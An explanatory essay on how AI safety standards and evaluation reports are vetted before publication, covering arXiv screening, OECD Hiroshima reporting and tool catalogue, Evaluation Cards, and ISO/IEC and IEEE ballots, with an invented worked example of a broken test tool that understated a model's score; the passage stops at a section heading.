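# How AI safety standards and third-party evaluation reports are checked before publication: screening and peer review

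## Screening, procedural approval and peer review: what each check can find

An AI safety standard sets out how organisations should design, test or manage AI systems to limit the harm those systems can do. An evaluation report describes tests of a particular AI system and draws conclusions about its capabilities, safeguards or risks. The report may come from the system's developer or from a third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests and reports on systems it did not develop. A risk report is a developer's argument about how large the risk from its own models is, usually supported in part by evaluation results.

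Governments and companies act on these texts. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and that the results could plausibly lead regulators to demand safety measures, take a model off the market or impose fines.

Hardly any reader can repeat the work, though, because that would take access to the same model, tasks, code and settings. Evaluators have reason to keep some of this private, since a model trained on the test questions will score too well. Small details also matter. Paskov and colleagues collected studies in which rewording questions substantially changed the scores, and one in which ten runs of the same test gave noisy results. The written account often can't substitute for access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled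 Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of guidelines for experiments with randomly assigned groups, describes a field whose reports make it hard to determine what the researchers did.

Readers rely on someone having looked at a document before publication, but "reviewed" can mean that person spent a minute on the abstract or weeks on the raw data.

### Relevance screening

Relevance screening checks that a document falls within the scope of a collection or programme, without judging whether its claims are right. A good example is arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post papers before peer review and where much AI research first appears. Volunteer subject experts, called moderators, look at the submissions to verify that the material is "appropriate and topical", as arXiv's *Submission Guidelines* put it. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper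 goes online. *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job, says that a moderator typically checks ten papers a day in about ten minutes, and that moderators are not referees.

A minute per paper leaves time for the title, the abstract and a glance at the pages. Besides checking a paper's topic, arXiv may decline work that lacks originality or significance, or that contains plagiarised or falsified content, but in practice a moderator can only act on falsification that is visible at a glance. For example, under a penalty that arXiv clarified in July 2026, authors now risk a year's suspension for submitting unchecked output from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind AI chatbots (CERN Courier, 2026). The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that do not exist, or a leftover note from the model telling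 the author to fill in the real numbers. A moderator can spot that note without understanding the experiment, but would have no visible sign of a problem if the author had filled in invented numbers.

Screening can also keep out sound work. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer-science section would now consider review articles (which survey existing research) and position papers (which argue for a view) only with proof that a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. In statements quoted by 404 Media, a technology news site, arXiv said that it receives hundreds of review articles every month and that other sections might follow. The Decoder, an AI news site, explained that moderators had let some of these papers in at their discretion, but neither type had ever been on the official list of accepted content, so the rule was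 not formally new. arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks, so it relies on peer review done elsewhere for these papers.

A paper that surveys AI safety standards, or argues for a new one, needs outside peer review before arXiv's computer-science section will accept it. A paper that reports new test results counts as ordinary research and is posted after a one-minute screening, even though it contains measurements that could be wrong.

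It is less clear how much the rule excludes. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used a language model to sort arXiv papers by title and abstract, which they understand to be what arXiv uses for its initial decision. Reviews, surveys and position papers made up 49.2% of the Computers & Society category, against 2.4% in computer vision, and safety was among the topics with high rates. Half the category is best treated as an upper limit on what the rule excludes, because some of those papers will come with proof of acceptance. The figure is also uncertain because Elazar and Antoniak could only approximate how moderators classify papers. They also doubt that the rule targets the right papers. They found more LLM-generated text in review papers than in other computer-science papers (21.4% against 14.0%), but there are so many more of the other papers that they estimate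 these include almost six times as many LLM-generated ones.

In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reported that arXiv received almost 9,000 support tickets and 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about double the number of submissions two years earlier. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each author to two new papers per calendar month, which Boboris called a stopgap.

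Other repositories have similar practices but differ in what they accept. Like arXiv, the social science repository SocArXiv does no peer review. It expects to post papers within three days, but under its *Moderation Policy* it welcomes reviews, essays and critiques.

### Completeness checks and procedural approval

In a completeness check, the checker compares the document with a list to see whether the author has supplied every required item, without judging the quality of any. arXiv does a little of this when it turns away abstract-only submissions and asks, in *Policies for specific content types*, for complete final drafts. The list for an evaluation report could be much longer. The practices that Paskov and colleagues recommended would make such a list: sample sizes, random seeds (numbers that let others repeat a program's random choices), the computing environment, the methods for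 drawing out a model's best performance, and the statistical tests.

A checklist of required items is useful because a missing item often hides a weak spot, and a clerk can find the gap in an hour. The clerk can confirm that a report has a paragraph on sample size, but it takes someone who knows statistics to judge whether the sample was big enough for the conclusion.

Procedural approval is a decision that the authors or the committee followed the prescribed steps. Standards bodies such as ISO/IEC and IEEE rely on it heavily, alongside technical comments on drafts and member ballots. The approver needs records of who voted and when, which comments came in, and what reply each received. With these, the approver can find a ballot that closed early or an objection that nobody answered, but not a wrong answer to an objection, because a reply that misses the point is logged the same way as one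 that settles it. Procedural approval is therefore weak evidence that the text is technically right, but it protects a dissenter's right to a reply, which experts on their own may not.

### Company review and public comment

In a company pre-publication review, the company whose system an evaluator has tested reads the report before release. Its powers depend on the purpose of the review. If it reads for confidentiality, it can ask the evaluator to redact text from the public version. If it reads for factual accuracy, it can propose corrections, which the evaluator is free to reject. If it has a right of approval, it can stop publication.

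The company often has better evidence than any outsider. Its engineers know which version of the model the evaluator received, which safeguards were on, and whether the service had a fault that week, so they can catch factual errors that an independent expert would miss. But its staff will look harder for errors that make the model look dangerous, because these lose the company money and damage its reputation, while an error that makes the model look safe does it no harm in the short run. A company review that finds no errors is therefore better evidence that the report doesn't overstate the model's danger than that it doesn't understate it, and safety readers worry mostly about understatement.

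Public comment is a period in which anyone may criticise a published draft before the final version. Commenters see only the draft and whatever the authors release with it. This works fairly well for standards, because the draft contains the whole standard. A small firm can point out that it could not carry out a clause, an engineer that two definitions conflict, and a lawyer that "adequate testing" has no settled meaning. Public comment works less well for evaluation reports, whose weak points tend to lie in unreleased data. Nobody has a duty to comment, so a lack of objections may mean only that nobody read the draft carefully.

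### Technical peer review, and labels that tell readers which check took place

In technical peer review, experts who did not produce the work examine its methods, evidence and conclusions. According to Milbank Memorial Fund, an American health-policy foundation, reviewers look at methodology, data, analysis and conclusions, which helps to maintain standards and lends credibility but cannot ensure that published work is valid. REL, a US government programme of regional education laboratories, somewhat overstated what review can do when it once explained it to the public as a way to verify that work makes a valid contribution to the evidence, so that the public can trust it. In AI, errors have survived expert checking in two prominent benchmarks, SWE-bench and FrontierMath.

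A reviewer who has only the manuscript can test whether the conclusions follow from the design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a rubric for this. For each principle, the reviewer notes what the manuscript claims and asks whether the study design supports it, with 33 detailed guidelines for a closer look. This can catch a claim about real-world danger that rests on a multiple-choice quiz. But the reviewer still has to trust the manuscript's account of what happened during the test. Checking that account requires the logs, which record step by step what the model did and what its tools returned.

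These checks differ so much that readers need to know which ones a text has been through. RAND, an American research institute, states this on its working papers. According to the notice on the paper by Paskov and colleagues, a RAND division had approved it for circulation, but formal peer review was not complete and no professional editor or proofreader had worked on the text. RAND allows anyone to quote the paper as long as they call it a working paper. Paskov and colleagues also thank thirteen named people for feedback, several of them specialists in AI policy. Under RAND's notice this feedback counts as informal comment, not expert review, so readers can give it less weight.

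*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a later RAND paper, had an independent review in place of that notice. Its authors had disclosed conflicts of interest, and RAND used reviewers with no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect. RAND gave them the full disclosure statement beforehand and asked whether the design of the interviews, workshop and scoring could favour the conflicted parties, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022), which underpin such reviews, call for findings based on sound methods and for documentation of data, assumptions and limitations.

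A reader learns much more from this statement than from the words "peer reviewed" alone. It covers the reviewers' independence and the questions they had to answer, but not what they objected to or whether they saw the interview notes and the individual scores.

### An invented example: 12 of 40 tasks

In an invented example, a third-party evaluator gives a model 40 tasks that test a dangerous skill. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the model can solve 50% of such tasks. The model solves 12, or 30%. The evaluator adds a 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error around a proportion, and gets roughly 18% to 45%. The whole interval is below 50%, so the evaluator reports that the model is below the threshold.

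The logs show that a tool was broken in 10 of the 28 failures, which the report does not mention. Each time the model tried to run its program on those tasks, the test software returned an error, whatever the program contained. Those ten results therefore reflect a fault in the evaluator's software rather than the model's ability.

| Treatment of the ten tasks | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
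| Count them as failures, as in the report | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18–45% |
| Leave them out | 12 of 30 (40%) | 25–58% |
| Suppose that the model had solved all ten | 22 of 40 (55%) | 40–69% |

A screener only has to check that the title is on topic and the abstract is competent before letting the report through. The completeness checker confirms that the report gives the number of tasks, the score, the interval and the model version. If the checklist requires logs, the checker only has to confirm that the evaluator attached them, and doesn't open the file. Whoever gives procedural approval only has to confirm that the lead author signed off and that every internal comment has a reply.

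The company could find the fault if the evaluator shares the logs and someone at the company reads through the failed tasks, but a confidentiality review gives no one a reason to do that when the test result is welcome. If the evaluator keeps the logs, the company can check little more than the public can. A member of the public can divide 12 by 40 and recompute the interval, but both figures are correct, so recomputing them won't reveal the fault. Beyond that, an outsider can only ask why the 28 tasks failed.

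A peer reviewer who has only the manuscript may well also ask for the missing evidence, and a good one would, but the evaluator may honestly answer that "the model was unable to complete the task". A reviewer with the logs can read the 28 failures, and by the third or fourth identical error message will suspect a fault in the tool. This requires access to the logs and time to read them, but no special brilliance. A company employee with both would in effect be doing the same review.

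The margin of error gave no warning because the Wilson formula uses only the number of successes, the number of tasks and the chosen confidence level. It describes how far the score might be off through chance, as if the 40 tasks were a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and it counts every recorded failure as a failure of the model. A broken tool pushes the score in the same direction each time, so running more tasks with it does not correct the error. If the evaluator ran 400 tasks with the same fault and recorded 120 successes, the interval would shrink to about 26% to 35%, and the result would look more certain despite the same mistake. Statisticians separate random error from systematic error for this reason. Paskov and colleagues place systematic error under internal validity, the degree to which results reflect the truth in the test setting rather than flaws in the method.

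The logs do not prove that the model is above the threshold either. Without the ten tasks, the score is 40%, still below the 50% threshold, but the interval now extends above 50%. Using 40% as an estimate for the full set also assumes that the ten tasks were about as hard as the other thirty, which may be false if only the harder tasks needed the tool. To reach the threshold on the full set, the model would have had to solve at least eight of the ten. The existing data cannot show whether it would have, so the reviewer should ask the evaluator to withdraw the conclusion, repair the tool and rerun those ten tasks.

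## The OECD and research repositories: accepting submissions without technical review

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which governments compare and coordinate their policies, runs two public collections of AI material submitted by others. One holds companies' reports on how they manage the risks of their AI, and the other is a catalogue of tools for making AI trustworthy. The OECD publishes submissions without testing whether they are correct, much as arXiv does with papers, but appearing on an OECD website suggests government backing, which appearing on arXiv does not.

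### The Hiroshima reports

The company reports grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 governments began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The G7 drew up a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, and later asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who applied it. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first round of answers in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They describe 39 questions in seven sections, on matters such as risk identification, security and incident handling, with no page limit or fixed format for answers.

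The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to answer every question and attest that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, then checks that the company is based in an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. The OECD publishes the submission in full without assessing its substance. Both the completeness check and the lack of substantive assessment date from the framework's first round, as Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) reported in the month of the launch.

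This process screens the author for relevance and checks the text for completeness. The rules also allowed the OECD to ask a company for supporting information, which would stay private, and to remove a company from the HAIP Brand, a web page with the names and logos of participants. It could remove a company for failing to report for over a year, ignoring a request for more material, supplying inaccurate information, or acting inconsistently with its own report. But the Secretariat does not assess substance, so evidence of inaccurate information or inconsistent conduct would probably have to come from outside, for example from a journalist or a former employee.

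A claim in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how little these checks can establish. In the security section, OpenAI wrote that an independent third party audits its security measures at least once a year, including its process for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The same answer covers the protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run the model without the developer's safeguards. A reader would want to know whether the auditor checked how OpenAI stores the weights, but OpenAI did not name the auditor in that answer, give the date of the last audit or link to its findings.

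The claim is plausible. OpenAI also wrote that its practices are aligned with ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two security schemes under which outside auditors commonly examine companies. But OpenAI's sentence would fit either a thorough inspection of how model weights are stored or a narrow audit of the customer service systems, and a member of the Secretariat who followed the rules would accept it in both cases. To tell which had happened, the Secretariat would need the auditor's report, or at least its statement of scope. The OECD could have asked for that in private, but its rules did not require it to.

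Even the completeness check is loose. One question was whether the company takes part in projects that support research on AI safety and tools for evaluating risk. OpenAI responded only by referring to another of its answers, which is mostly about labelling and watermarking AI-generated images, video and audio. A checker would still count the question as answered. About a third of the 24 submissions that Bogen and colleagues read relied on cross-references to earlier answers, and several companies marked multiple questions as "not applicable". The submissions ranged from 9 to 60 pages.

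### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD tested a new version with organisations from seven countries and launched it on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) explained that version 2.0 distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that only deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. The form is simpler, which should help small firms, and it covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

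These changes should make the reports easier to compare. In the first round, Bogen and colleagues found that eight companies wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or did something else. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A reader comparing two companies' testing could easily find a general policy from one and a test of a named model from the other. Sorting companies by role helps with that, but it doesn't show whether the testing took place.

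The OECD now states on its list of submitted reports that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the content of submissions before publication. Its earlier rules ruled out only an assessment of substance. It is unclear whether the Secretariat still checks that every question has an answer. Staff could do this without reviewing the content, and an online form could do it automatically. A cautious reader should assume that nobody at the OECD has read a report before it is published.

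The new terms make it clearer that the company alone is responsible for the accuracy of its report and for any secret it reveals, even by accident. The company must also confirm that it has the necessary internal authorisations. The terms therefore require only the company's own review before publication, and its lawyers have more reason to look for trade secrets and legal exposure than for flattering descriptions of its safety work.

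Companies seem comfortable with the arrangement. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by the launch, and the OECD lists 31 reports dated 2 October 2026. Their authors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea.

### The catalogue of tools

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists software, guidelines, training material and ways of measuring AI systems. Anyone can submit an entry through a form, with a description of at most 80 words and at least one link to the tool. The OECD also automatically adds projects from GitHub, a code-sharing site, if they deal with an issue such as safety or bias and are popular enough, measured by how many users have bookmarked or copied them. The OECD gives the popularity cut-off as the 90th percentile in one passage and the 99th in another on the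 same page. ChatGPT fills in some of the fields that classify the tool, such as its purpose and intended users, and a later review covers the quality of these data.

The OECD gives conflicting accounts of whether it vets the entries. It promises on the submission form to vet each one before publishing it, and writes on the page describing the catalogue that the Secretariat vets submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity". But in that page's footer, it describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". In separate disclosures, it says that it and its partners do not independently verify the accuracy, completeness or validity of what third parties submit.

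The statements in the submission form and the footer are compatible if the staff check that an entry is a sober description of a relevant tool but don't evaluate the tool itself. That is probably what happens, but the OECD does not say so. Someone who reads only the submission form will think much better of the catalogue than someone who reads the footer.

The only reason the OECD gives for removing an entry is that nobody has updated it for two years. It has no rule for removing a tool that turns out not to work, so such a tool can apparently stay listed as long as its owner keeps updating the entry.

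Evaluation results can also be added to the OECD catalogue through the same process. A June 2026 entry describes how Amazon used its own safety framework to evaluate its model Nova Premier for risks that include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It appeared a day after an entry for a tool that detects wasted water in Amazon's buildings. The catalogue has no stricter procedure for the evaluation, even though an error in it could leave a dangerous ability undetected, whereas Amazon might lose some money from an error in the water tool.

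Version 2.0 of the HAIP questionnaire also connects to the catalogue, so companies can refer to tools they already use and contribute new ones. A company can therefore write a catalogue entry about its own tool and then cite that entry in its own report. A reader who follows the reference from one OECD page to another may mistake the entry for independent support.

There is some evidence that doubtful methods have entered the catalogue. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a study for the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, examined 18 AI governance tools that governments and multilateral organisations use. According to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, 38% of the tools included "faulty fixes", such as measurement methods unsuitable outside their original use. Kaye and Dixon also examined the OECD catalogue, which Dixon had helped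 to create.

IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* reported that critics of three methods had found 15 entries in the OECD's repository that used or mentioned at least one of them. One was the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law, under which a hiring process looks suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. The others were SHAP and LIME, two techniques for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output. An entry can mention a method without misusing it, so the 15 entries needed a closer look but were not necessarily flawed. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, agreed with the concerns and said that the OECD could not vet every tool. The OECD's popularity threshold would not have helped, because SHAP and LIME are among the most widely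 used techniques of their kind.

### Open admission and mistaken endorsement

The OECD has good reasons to publish submissions without checking them. The first 24 submissions, with 39 questions each, contain more than 900 answers. Many describe internal practices that an outsider could confirm only with documents and interviews. Skipping these checks let the OECD move quickly. The deadline for the first round was 15 April 2025, and Bogen and colleagues report that the first 19 reports were public at the beginning of May.

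Participation is also voluntary, so a host with strict requirements may receive no reports. Researchers at the University of Tokyo heard objections to ranking or scoring the reports when they interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and then consulted stakeholders. Small firms would probably find an audit hardest to afford, and three of the first 24 participants had fewer than ten employees.

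The argument about gatekeeping also has some merit, because experts do not yet agree on what good AI risk management consists of. A strict reviewer in 2023 might well have told companies to use SHAP or LIME. A collection that accepts competing approaches lets researchers compare them. Even an unverified report is of some use to them, because it puts the company's claims on record. A customer or regulator can now ask OpenAI for the audit it described.

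This depends on readers knowing that nobody has checked the contents, and companies have an incentive to suggest otherwise. Holistic AI (2024), which sells AI governance software and audits, announced in a press release that the catalogue included several of its products, and called the catalogue a source of "robust solutions". On its website, the company wrote that the OECD had "accepted" the tools, and introduced the list as "the approved tools". One of them was a bias audit that employers could buy to comply with a New York City law, and those employers would have good reason to care whether the OECD had examined the audit or only listed it.

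We cannot tell from one vendor's marketing how many customers believed it. Holistic AI also had some excuse, because the OECD tells contributors that it will vet their tools. The OECD's promotion of the HAIP reports is similarly ambiguous. In its press release on version 2.0, the OECD (2026) wrote that participants provide "comparable information on their AI practices" and that this fosters trust and accountability. Participants also appear under an official-sounding brand name, but the OECD states in its disclaimer that the brand neither endorses a company's practices nor certifies that the company complies with the code of conduct.

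The disclaimer is clear, but it is on the OECD's website, so someone who sees the OECD's name in a vendor's press release may never read it. RAND's notice on its working papers works better because it is part of the document. The OECD could likewise print on every report what its staff had checked and that the answers are the company's own.

Readers would learn still more from a label on each answer. OpenAI's claim about its annual audit, for example, could be labeled as reported by the company without a supporting document. Labeling would take far less work than the stronger verification that Bogen and colleagues recommend, because it would only require checking whether a company had supplied a document, not judging the document. Labels would also give companies a reason to supply documents.

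### Evaluation Cards: labels on individual scores

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, already does something similar for test results. Its Evaluation Cards collect scores that developers and outside evaluators have published, and details of how they were obtained. The coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* explains that every score must be traceable to a specific document, such as a paper or a developer's description of its model. If the developer and an outside evaluator have both tested a model on the same benchmark, the card shows the two results side by side.

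The coalition also leaves a cell empty if the developer has not published a score, even where the model's other results would allow a decent guess. Readers could easily mistake an estimate for a measurement once someone had copied it into another table. The empty cell also shows that the developer has not reported a score, though not why. The developer may have skipped the test, or run it and disliked the result.

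The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* reports that only about 3% of the scores in the coalition's collection come with complete documentation of the test setup. That documentation includes how many attempts the model had, how long it could reason, and which version of the harness (the software that runs the test) the evaluator used. Differences in any of these can change a score, so the cards warn readers when two results are not comparable. The other 97% of scores may still be correct, but an outsider who wanted to repeat those tests would have to guess part of the setup.

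According to the same guide, policymakers can fairly state what share of a model's results come from independent evaluators, as long as they give the date of the data, because the collection changes. In the guide's example, 69% of a leading model's results came from third parties, but some categories of test had no independent results. Policymakers cannot fairly call a model the safest based on the cards. The coalition does not rank or certify models, and it describes a published score as a claim that nobody has audited.

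A card alone would not have exposed the broken tool in the hypothetical 40-task evaluation. If the evaluator had left the harness field blank, someone might have asked about the software, but a card with every field filled in would look exemplary. Once someone had found the fault, anyone with a source for the correct figure could report the error through the card. The coalition keeps a record of the versions when it makes a correction.

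## ISO/IEC and IEEE: technical comments and ballots

International standards bodies publish a text only after their members have commented on drafts and voted, whereas the OECD publishes companies' reports without asking anyone to approve the contents. The members of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. IEEE, an association of engineers, wrote IEEE 7001, which individuals voted on instead of countries.

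ISO (2023) describes 42001 as the world's first standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation tries to develop or use AI responsibly. It applies to organisations of any size and does not go into the details of particular AI applications. In the latest edition of the Directives, the rulebook for ISO and IEC committees, ISO/IEC (2026) ban management-system standards from including test methods or performance levels for an organisation's products. A company that follows 42001 therefore needs a process for managing AI risk, but the voters on the standard, however well informed, could not use their ballot to settle how many tasks a test of dangerous skills should include or which score is too high.

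The latest Directives came into force on 5 October 2026. ISO (2026) had told its committees in May that the new edition would replace several separate rulebooks without changing current practice on management-system standards. One of these rulebooks belonged to JTC 1, the joint information technology committee that oversees SC 42. ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023) dates from the same year as 42001's final ballot. Some time limits have changed since then; national bodies had eight weeks to vote in that ballot and would now have six.

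### The test of need and the first draft

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 first studied whether a management-system standard was needed. By September 2020 it had started the project, one of 11 it added in a year, according to its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2020).

Under the current Directives, whoever proposes a standard must make "a substantial case for the market relevance of the proposal". The proposer lists existing standards and regulations on the subject and explains how the new work would avoid duplicating them. A management-system standard needs an additional justification covering, for example, whether there is market demand for audits against it and whether small organisations could use it. An ISO and IEC task force decides on this justification before the committee votes. The 2022 version of ISO's *New Work Item Proposal* form already required a justification study.

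The committee's participating members then vote. These are the national bodies that have promised to take an active part. Observers can comment but don't vote on the proposal. Two-thirds of those voting must approve. In a committee as large as SC 42, which had 31 participating members in 2020, at least five of the members that approve must also nominate experts to do the work. A national body that votes against must give a reason in writing, but the secretariat may not judge whether the reason is good.

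The test shows that enough countries want the standard and will supply people to write it, but it provides little evidence that the standard would reduce harm. Companies may want a certificate to show their customers, and a proposal that met this demand could pass as easily as one that would prevent accidents.

The experts then draft the text in a working group. ISO/IEC (2023) list SC 42's Working Group 1 on the final draft of 42001. The group may have a first draft to work from, because the Directives ask proposers to supply one if they can, and NIST, the American standards agency, writes "zero drafts" for committees to start from. Participating members appoint most of the experts, who act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent their countries. An expert therefore doesn't have to follow her national body's instructions, though an engineer at an AI company still has an employer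 with an interest in the outcome.

ISO and IEC now automatically cancel projects that don't reach the final ballot within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. ISO/IEC 42001 was already under way on 7 September 2020, and its final ballot opened on 6 October 2023, so it would probably have needed the extension. The deadline suits a fast-moving field but also pressures committees to settle for wording that everyone can accept. A committee that can't resolve the technical issues in time may instead publish a Technical Specification, which requires less agreement than a full standard.

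### Committee comments and the meaning of consensus

Once the working group agrees on a draft, the committee circulates it to participating and observing members for at least eight weeks. This is the main stage for technical comments. The committee must respond to every comment, and if two participating members disagree with the secretariat's plan for the draft, the committee has to discuss it at a meeting. Further drafts can follow until the chair judges that the participating members have reached consensus. The chair can skip this stage, but shouldn't if that could compromise consensus or the document's quality.

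Suppose a draft requires companies to monitor their AI systems after release, and a national body objects that the requirement means nothing without a minimum frequency. The committee could require a monthly check. It could also write "at planned intervals", which would let a company check once every five years, or keep the text and explain that needs vary too much for a fixed rule. Any of these would meet the committee's duty to respond to the comment.

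ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are concerned and whether the opposition is important enough to count. They must try in good faith to resolve opposition that counts, but they don't have to succeed. They record any other objection and continue.

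In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) supported a nine-month extension for a project that classifies AI methods and capabilities. The entry lists "Objection: United Kingdom" under the resolution, but does not give the reasons for the objection or any replies from other members.

### The enquiry ballot and the final ballot

The next vote, called the enquiry ballot, lasts 12 weeks and is open to every national body, including those that have taken no part in the committee. A body can vote for the draft, vote against it or abstain. It can't make its approval conditional on changes, so a body that finds the text unacceptable has to vote against it and give technical reasons.

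A draft passes if it meets both of these requirements:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions are not counted, and neither are negative votes submitted without technical comments. The two approval requirements also count different voters. The one-quarter limit on negative votes covers votes from all national bodies, while the two-thirds majority counts only participating members. The Japanese Standards Association (JSA) described the same distinction in its summary of a 2026 ISO resolution on projects shared by several committees, where only participating members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds.

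Suppose that 30 participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against, that no other country votes, and that all nine opponents give technical reasons. The draft has 70% in favour, which clears the two-thirds requirement, but it fails because 30% of the votes are against. Small changes can reverse this result:

| Votes cast | Participating members in favour | Share of all votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
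| 21 for, 9 against, all from participating members | 21 of 30 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | Fails |
| The same, but two opponents give no technical reasons | 21 of 28 (75%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | Passes |
| 21 for, 9 against, plus 6 for from other countries | 21 of 30 (70%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | Passes |
| 18 for, 12 against, plus 30 for from other countries | 18 of 30 (60%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | Fails |

If only participating members vote, the limit on votes against means that a draft needs 75% in favour, so the two-thirds requirement has no effect. When other countries also vote, the requirement stops them from pushing through a text that too many participating members oppose. In the second row, nobody has changed their mind about the draft, but it passes because two opponents left out their reasons.

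After the enquiry ballot, the secretariat sends the national bodies a report with every comment and its own observation on each. A draft that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, it must hold either a final ballot or another enquiry ballot. If a draft fails, the committee can revise it, turn it into a Technical Specification or cancel the project.

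The final ballot on ISO/IEC 42001 ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023), and ISO published the standard later that month. The current thresholds for a final ballot are the same as for an enquiry ballot, but the committee may no longer make technical changes. It files any comments as "noted for future consideration". A country that spots a technical error at this point must either vote against the whole standard and hope enough others do the same, or accept the error for now. After publication, ISO and IEC issue corrections only for inadvertent errors or ambiguities that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use. Other changes have to wait for a revision or amendment.

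### IEEE 7001 and its three checks

IEEE 7001 covers the transparency of autonomous systems, such as driverless cars and care robots. It sets out measurable levels of transparency, with separate requirements for groups such as users and accident investigators. A tester can check compliance by examining the machine itself, whereas an auditor checking compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 inspects an organisation.

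IEEE has separate bodies to check scope, content and procedure. Before a working group starts writing, the New Standards Committee reviews the project's proposed title, scope and purpose, and whether it is needed. This is close to relevance screening, since there is no finished draft to examine.

When the working group has a draft, IEEE forms a balloting group of people who want to vote on it. Each member declares an interest category, such as producer, user or academic, and IEEE requires a balance so that no category dominates. Members can approve the draft, disapprove with comments or abstain. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those who vote for or against must approve. For example, if 80 people in a group of 100 return ballots and 10 of them abstain, the draft needs 53 of the remaining 70 votes to pass.

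The people who resolve the comments must try to satisfy those who disapproved. They then send the changes, the unresolved objections and their replies back to the whole balloting group, whose members can change their votes. An engineer who missed a flaw on her first reading can read another member's objection and withdraw her approval. In a journal's peer review, the editor and the author might be the only people who see an objection.

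Finally, the Review Committee checks the record, including the ballot figures and the handling of comments, and recommends to IEEE's Standards Board whether to approve the standard. This approval is procedural, so the balloting group would have to notice if the standard defined a level of transparency that nobody could measure in practice. ISO and IEC leave more of the procedural check to the committee that develops the standard. Its secretariat helps run the project and is also responsible for ensuring that the committee follows the Directives.

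### Whether a ballot is peer review

In some ways a ballot is tougher than a journal's peer review. A journal typically asks a few reviewers, and the editor can publish over their objections. An ISO/IEC draft goes to dozens of national bodies, the committee has to answer every comment, and a large enough minority can block publication. Many commenters have worked with AI systems or audits for years and can catch requirements that look sensible but would be impossible to carry out.

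The voters are less independent than a journal's peer reviewers, however, who may not review their own papers. Before work on a project can begin, at least five of SC 42's participating members must approve it and promise experts for it. These same countries later vote on the text their experts helped to write.

National bodies also represent interests when they vote. The Directives make each one responsible for taking account of "all relevant interests at their national level" when it organises its input. A country's vote in favour may mean that its specialists think the text is right, or that its companies, regulators and consumer groups can all accept it. Nobody checks whether a national body has the expertise to vote. The Directives allow a participating member that consistently lacks the expertise to step down to observer, but do not require it to. If it stays, its vote counts as much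 as that of a country with a panel of specialists.

The most important difference is that nobody has to test a requirement, even in a small trial, before voting on it. A clause can therefore become part of an international standard because experienced people find it reasonable. The Directives do allow for tests between laboratories, and pause a project's deadlines while these take place. This works well for a measuring method, because several laboratories can measure the same sample and compare results. The equivalent for 42001 would be to introduce the management system in some organisations and see whether they had fewer serious incidents than similar organisations without it. That would take years, and incidents may be too rare or too poorly recorded to give a clear answer.

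Some parts of a standard call for negotiation, such as how much paperwork is fair to ask of a firm with ten employees. No experiment can settle that, and a vote among the people affected is a decent way to decide. But whether an annual review would catch most faults in an AI system is a question of fact, and a 75% majority can be wrong about it. An ISO/IEC ballot is good evidence that a text is acceptable and probably workable, but much weaker evidence that following it makes AI safer, a claim that a peer reviewer would want to see supported by data.

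Readers also can't tell whether a clause passed unopposed or over the objections of several countries. The Directives bar journalists from committee meetings and forbid participants to comment publicly on the positions others took there. ISO's page for 42001 lists the price, 225 Swiss francs, but not the result of the vote.

### Who takes part, and what objectors can do

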